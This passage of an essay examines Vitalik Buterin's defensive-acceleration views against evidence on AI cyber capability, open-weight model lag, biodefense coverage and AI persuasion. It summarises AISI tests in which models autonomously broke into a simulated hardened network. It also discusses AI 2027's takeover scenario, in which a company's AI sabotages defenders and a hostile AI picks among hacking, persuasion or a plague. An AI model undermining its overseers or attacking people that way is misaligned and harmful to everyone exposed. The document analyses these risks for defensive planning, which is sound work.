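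Fitting a large open model's abilities onto a home computer takes longer. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model running on one gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory would match GLM-5.2, a leading open model, in roughly 18 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. If Osman is right, this level of ability will go from the frontier to a home computer in about two years. An ordinary laptop is less powerful, so reaching it might take another year or so.

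A home computer would also be slower. In one AISI test, described below, a typical successful attack took 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a home computer would need about eight and a half days, though the real time would probably be shorter because models read text faster than they write it. Such a delay would inconvenience an attacker but would hardly prevent the attack.

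Training a model is harder than running one. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would take a single chip about 318 years. For the chip to finish in a month, developers would have to reduce the work about 3,800-fold. If they cut the work to a third every year, that would take seven and a half years, or somewhat less if home chips also improved. Five years may therefore be reasonable, or a little short, for training such a model at home. But an attacker who can download a finished model doesn't need to train one.

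Buterin used the five-year figure to explain why liability and the soft pause were temporary. If existing abilities reach home computers in two years, rules that cover only data centers will be useful for up to three years less than he assumed. A pause would also slow the next generation of home models, since small developers learn a lot from large ones, but it would do little about models people have already downloaded.

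### Cyberattacks and cyber defense

The evidence of growing danger is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, tasks become 64 times as long in four years, so a defense that takes four years to install will face far more elaborate attacks than the ones its designers tested. AISI also found that models could complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and, by 2025, some expert-level tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience.

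In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in capability that AISI had seen. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. The improvement was therefore not limited to one company's models.

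AISI's experts had planted vulnerabilities in its earlier simulations. For a harder test, AISI built Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, and planted no route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published in December. The network had encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitored each machine for malicious activity. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research systems.

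GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had no instructions beyond the goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which models had not done in any earlier AISI simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

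The test left out several protections that a careful company would have. No security staff were watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows's main defenses for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

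The result is good evidence that models can do original research on how to attack a network, but much weaker evidence that they can evade capable staff for 15 hours. It matters most for the many organizations that have no such staff. At $168 an attempt, attacking a thousand of them would cost $168,000. Each could use the same model to test its own network for $168, but would then have to pay for repairs.

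AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model, but nobody can recall an open one. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, which had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. The newer estimate comes partly from 70 short tasks and partly from longer simulated attacks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Barry found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

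Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The gap looks wider on the hardest tasks. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their benchmark gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can turn this into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All 41 vulnerabilities came from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, but its safeguards did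 not stop it from helping with attacks.

If open models match the Zero Energy result four to seven months after AISI's announcement, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability between April and July 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release would give earlier dates. AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, and Kimi K3's low score is a reason to expect a longer wait.

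Even seven months is a short time for defenders. If a software company publishes an update for a hole that affects 10,000 machines, and each month the owners install it on half of the machines that still need it, 625 machines remain vulnerable after four months and 78 after seven. An attacker may need only one of them. AI could find the hole and write the update in an afternoon, but the owners might not install it any sooner.

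Buterin remained confident about the long run. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that in September 2026 he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", if people get organized. He argued that an AI able to prove famous theorems can also prove that a complicated program is secure. He said almost 90% of his wealth was still in cryptocurrency, which would suffer badly if he was wrong. Keeping it there shows some confidence, though he had held most of the cryptocurrency since long before AI could attack networks.

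He also acknowledged that the main difficulty is defining "secure". The definition for one program can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important. An AI could then prove that the program meets the definition even though the program is still vulnerable.

In his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin accepted that less important software would keep its bugs, because companies would use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He thought this didn't matter as long as the systems that keep people alive were secure. By September 2026 he wanted developers to verify whole programs, not just the parts they considered critical. This higher standard makes sense when an attacker can combine several small flaws, as AI models did in AISI's simulation, but it also delays full deployment.

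In October 2026, Buterin wrote that the world needs "all the time possible" to review old code and verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, an Argentine news report, says he was supporting Moonshot's decision to leave advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its next model, Kimi 3.1. He thought limiting what a model can do was much less serious than limiting who may use it. He feared a society that gives people different levels of access to AI based on their credentials and nationality.

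This approach can delay attacks without identity checks, so it suits d/acc better than a licensing scheme. But volunteers looking for holes in their own software need a model with some of the same skills that attackers want. If open models lack those skills and companies reserve the best closed models for approved customers, the volunteers may have to wait as long as the attackers do to get them.

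### Biological threats and defenses

AISI found that AI models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. The models also outperformed experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments.

A high score on these tests does not mean that a beginner could make a dangerous virus, because that also takes equipment, materials and laboratory practice. AISI reports that models are increasingly able to help people during laboratory work, so lack of practice may become less of an obstacle. Expert knowledge is probably already widely available, but it is much less certain when that knowledge becomes enough to cause a pandemic.

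Most of the delay in defenses is in deployment. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin complained that vaccine programs had stalled after delivering faster than anyone expected during Covid. He thought nearly everyone who studied indoor air agreed that rooms should have filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light, but he saw little effort to install them. He estimated that many of the neglected measures needed no coercion and at most about $5 billion of government money.

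Private funding is small compared with that estimate. iProUP reports that Buterin has committed $40 million to secure hardware, biological defense and cybersecurity together, less than 1% of $5 billion. His fund Balvi has spent more, but much of its work is research rather than installing filters in schools.

Partial deployment helps less than one might expect. Buterin's 18-fold reduction in transmission combines a factor of 4 from clean air, 3 from testing and quarantine, and 1.5 from stronger immunity, and it requires everyone to have these protections. If only half of transmission would have happened in rooms with clean air, the other half continues as before, and clean air reduces total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.

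The table applies the same coverage to all three defenses and assumes that they work independently of one another.

| Coverage of each defense | Combined reduction in transmission |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 2.9-fold |
| 75% | 6.1-fold |
| 90% | 11-fold |
| 100% | 18-fold |

At half coverage, the defenses stop an outbreak only if each case would otherwise infect fewer than about three people. Covid's original strain was near that limit, and measles is far above it. Coverage has to reach roughly 90% before transmission falls by the factor of 10 to 20 that Buterin gave. Rich cities could reach that level long before poor ones, where the virus could keep spreading and mutating.

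Early detection could be cheaper because a city can monitor wastewater without entering every building. The common PCR test copies genetic sequences that scientists already know, so it can't discover a new virus. Buterin wanted devices that read unfamiliar sequences in the air or water as they appear. He thought good analysis of public data might have caught Covid a month earlier. If cases double every five days, an alarm raised a month earlier comes six doublings sooner, when there are 1/64 as many cases, but that benefit is lost if officials spend the month debating whether the alarm is real.

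### Persuasion and information defense

Community Notes was probably the most widely deployed defense on Buterin's list, but a note helps only the people who see it. Suppose that a false post gets half of its remaining views in every six-hour period. A note that appears after six hours can reach half of the audience. After 12 hours it can reach a quarter, and after a day only about 6%. Requiring approval from people with different political views makes notes more trustworthy, but also slower to appear.

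AI also makes it possible to persuade people in private. AISI ran large-scale experiments, published in *Science*, on what makes conversational AI persuasive. Other people don't see the false claims a chatbot makes in a private conversation, so they can't write a note about them. A tool that works well on public posts can therefore leave people unprotected against this newer threat.

An assistant on the user's own device could see the conversation. In his July 2025 reply, Buterin cited Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans messages on a person's phone for suspicious web addresses, fraudulent cryptocurrency accounts and known rumors. He called such projects "scattered pilots" and admitted that universal adoption would be very difficult on short timelines. Scam protection has an obvious market because people can see how much money it saves them, but buyers will find it hard to choose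 an assistant that improves their political judgment, because that improvement is hard to measure.

Prediction markets could reduce the damage by giving people forecasts that cost money to manipulate. In the 2042 story, a market gives a 60% chance of at least 10,000 infections, and residents take the news more seriously. But a good forecast protects only the people who look at and trust it, and a persuasive AI could try to convince people that the market is corrupt.

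### The reply to *AI 2027*

In his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin also questioned the scenario's account of medicine. In the scenario, people can cure cancer and aging by 2029, yet a biological attack kills nearly all of them in mid-2030. He thought a society with such advanced medicine would also have much better protection against disease, perhaps including a wearable device that could make and inject treatments on the spot.

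This is a good criticism of the scenario's consistency. Kokotajlo accepted that real events would probably be messier than the attack he and his colleagues had described, but still expected humanity to lose. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, running to about 2035, that explained who would build the defenses and when.

Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would find this difficult. In the scenario, nobody can build the AI analysts that protect people from persuasion until 2028, and by then the leading company's AI might already be undermining anyone who tries. Analysts ready at the start of 2029 would be a year and a half early for the attack in mid-2030, but a year late if the AI could begin sabotaging the work at the start of 2028. Defenders need to be ready before a hostile AI can interfere with their preparations, which may be long before it can win a war.

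Kokotajlo would have been more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was improving itself very rapidly. He also thought at least one of them would need an AI that was truly on people's side, and that the extra work of building one would set a company back more than three months. Open models have recently lagged by three to four months, which suggests that a close race is possible under present conditions. It doesn't show that the race would stay close once the leader's AI was doing most of the research, or that any of the competitors would be trustworthy.

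Although Buterin was optimistic about fast defenses, he concluded that slowing superintelligence was still worthwhile, because its arrival would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He expected defense and delay to support each other, since some of the secure hardware that protects against hackers could also help inspectors verify a treaty on AI chips.

### When one defense is weak

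In the 2024 interview, Buterin argued that strong defenses can compensate for a weak one. He gave the historical example of cannons, which made castles much less useful, but he thought it was unclear whether warfare as a whole favored attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. One listener objected that nuclear weapons make physical attack overwhelmingly easier than defense, and asked how secure computers could make up for weak protection against a virus.

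The answer depends on whether an attacker must defeat every defense or only one. For example, an AI might have a 5% chance of succeeding by hacking, 5% by persuasion and 60% by releasing a plague. If it can try all three and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 64%. Better cyber defense that cuts the hacking chance to 1% would lower the total only to about 62%. Halving the plague's chance of success instead would lower it to about 37%.

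Cyber defense helps much more if the AI can make the virus only by breaking into a laboratory's computers. The AI then has to succeed at both steps, so its chance is 5% of 60%, or 3%. Cutting the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1% reduces this to 0.6%. Buterin's argument works for attacks like this one but fails if the AI can avoid the computers by persuading or paying somebody in the laboratory.

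An attacker that can choose its route can target the area where defenses are furthest behind, so progress in one area doesn't make up for delay in another. If cyber defenses are ready five years before they are needed and biological defenses are four years late, people are still exposed to biological attacks for four years. More secure wallets and faster Community Notes, for example, don't protect people from airborne disease in buildings without clean air.
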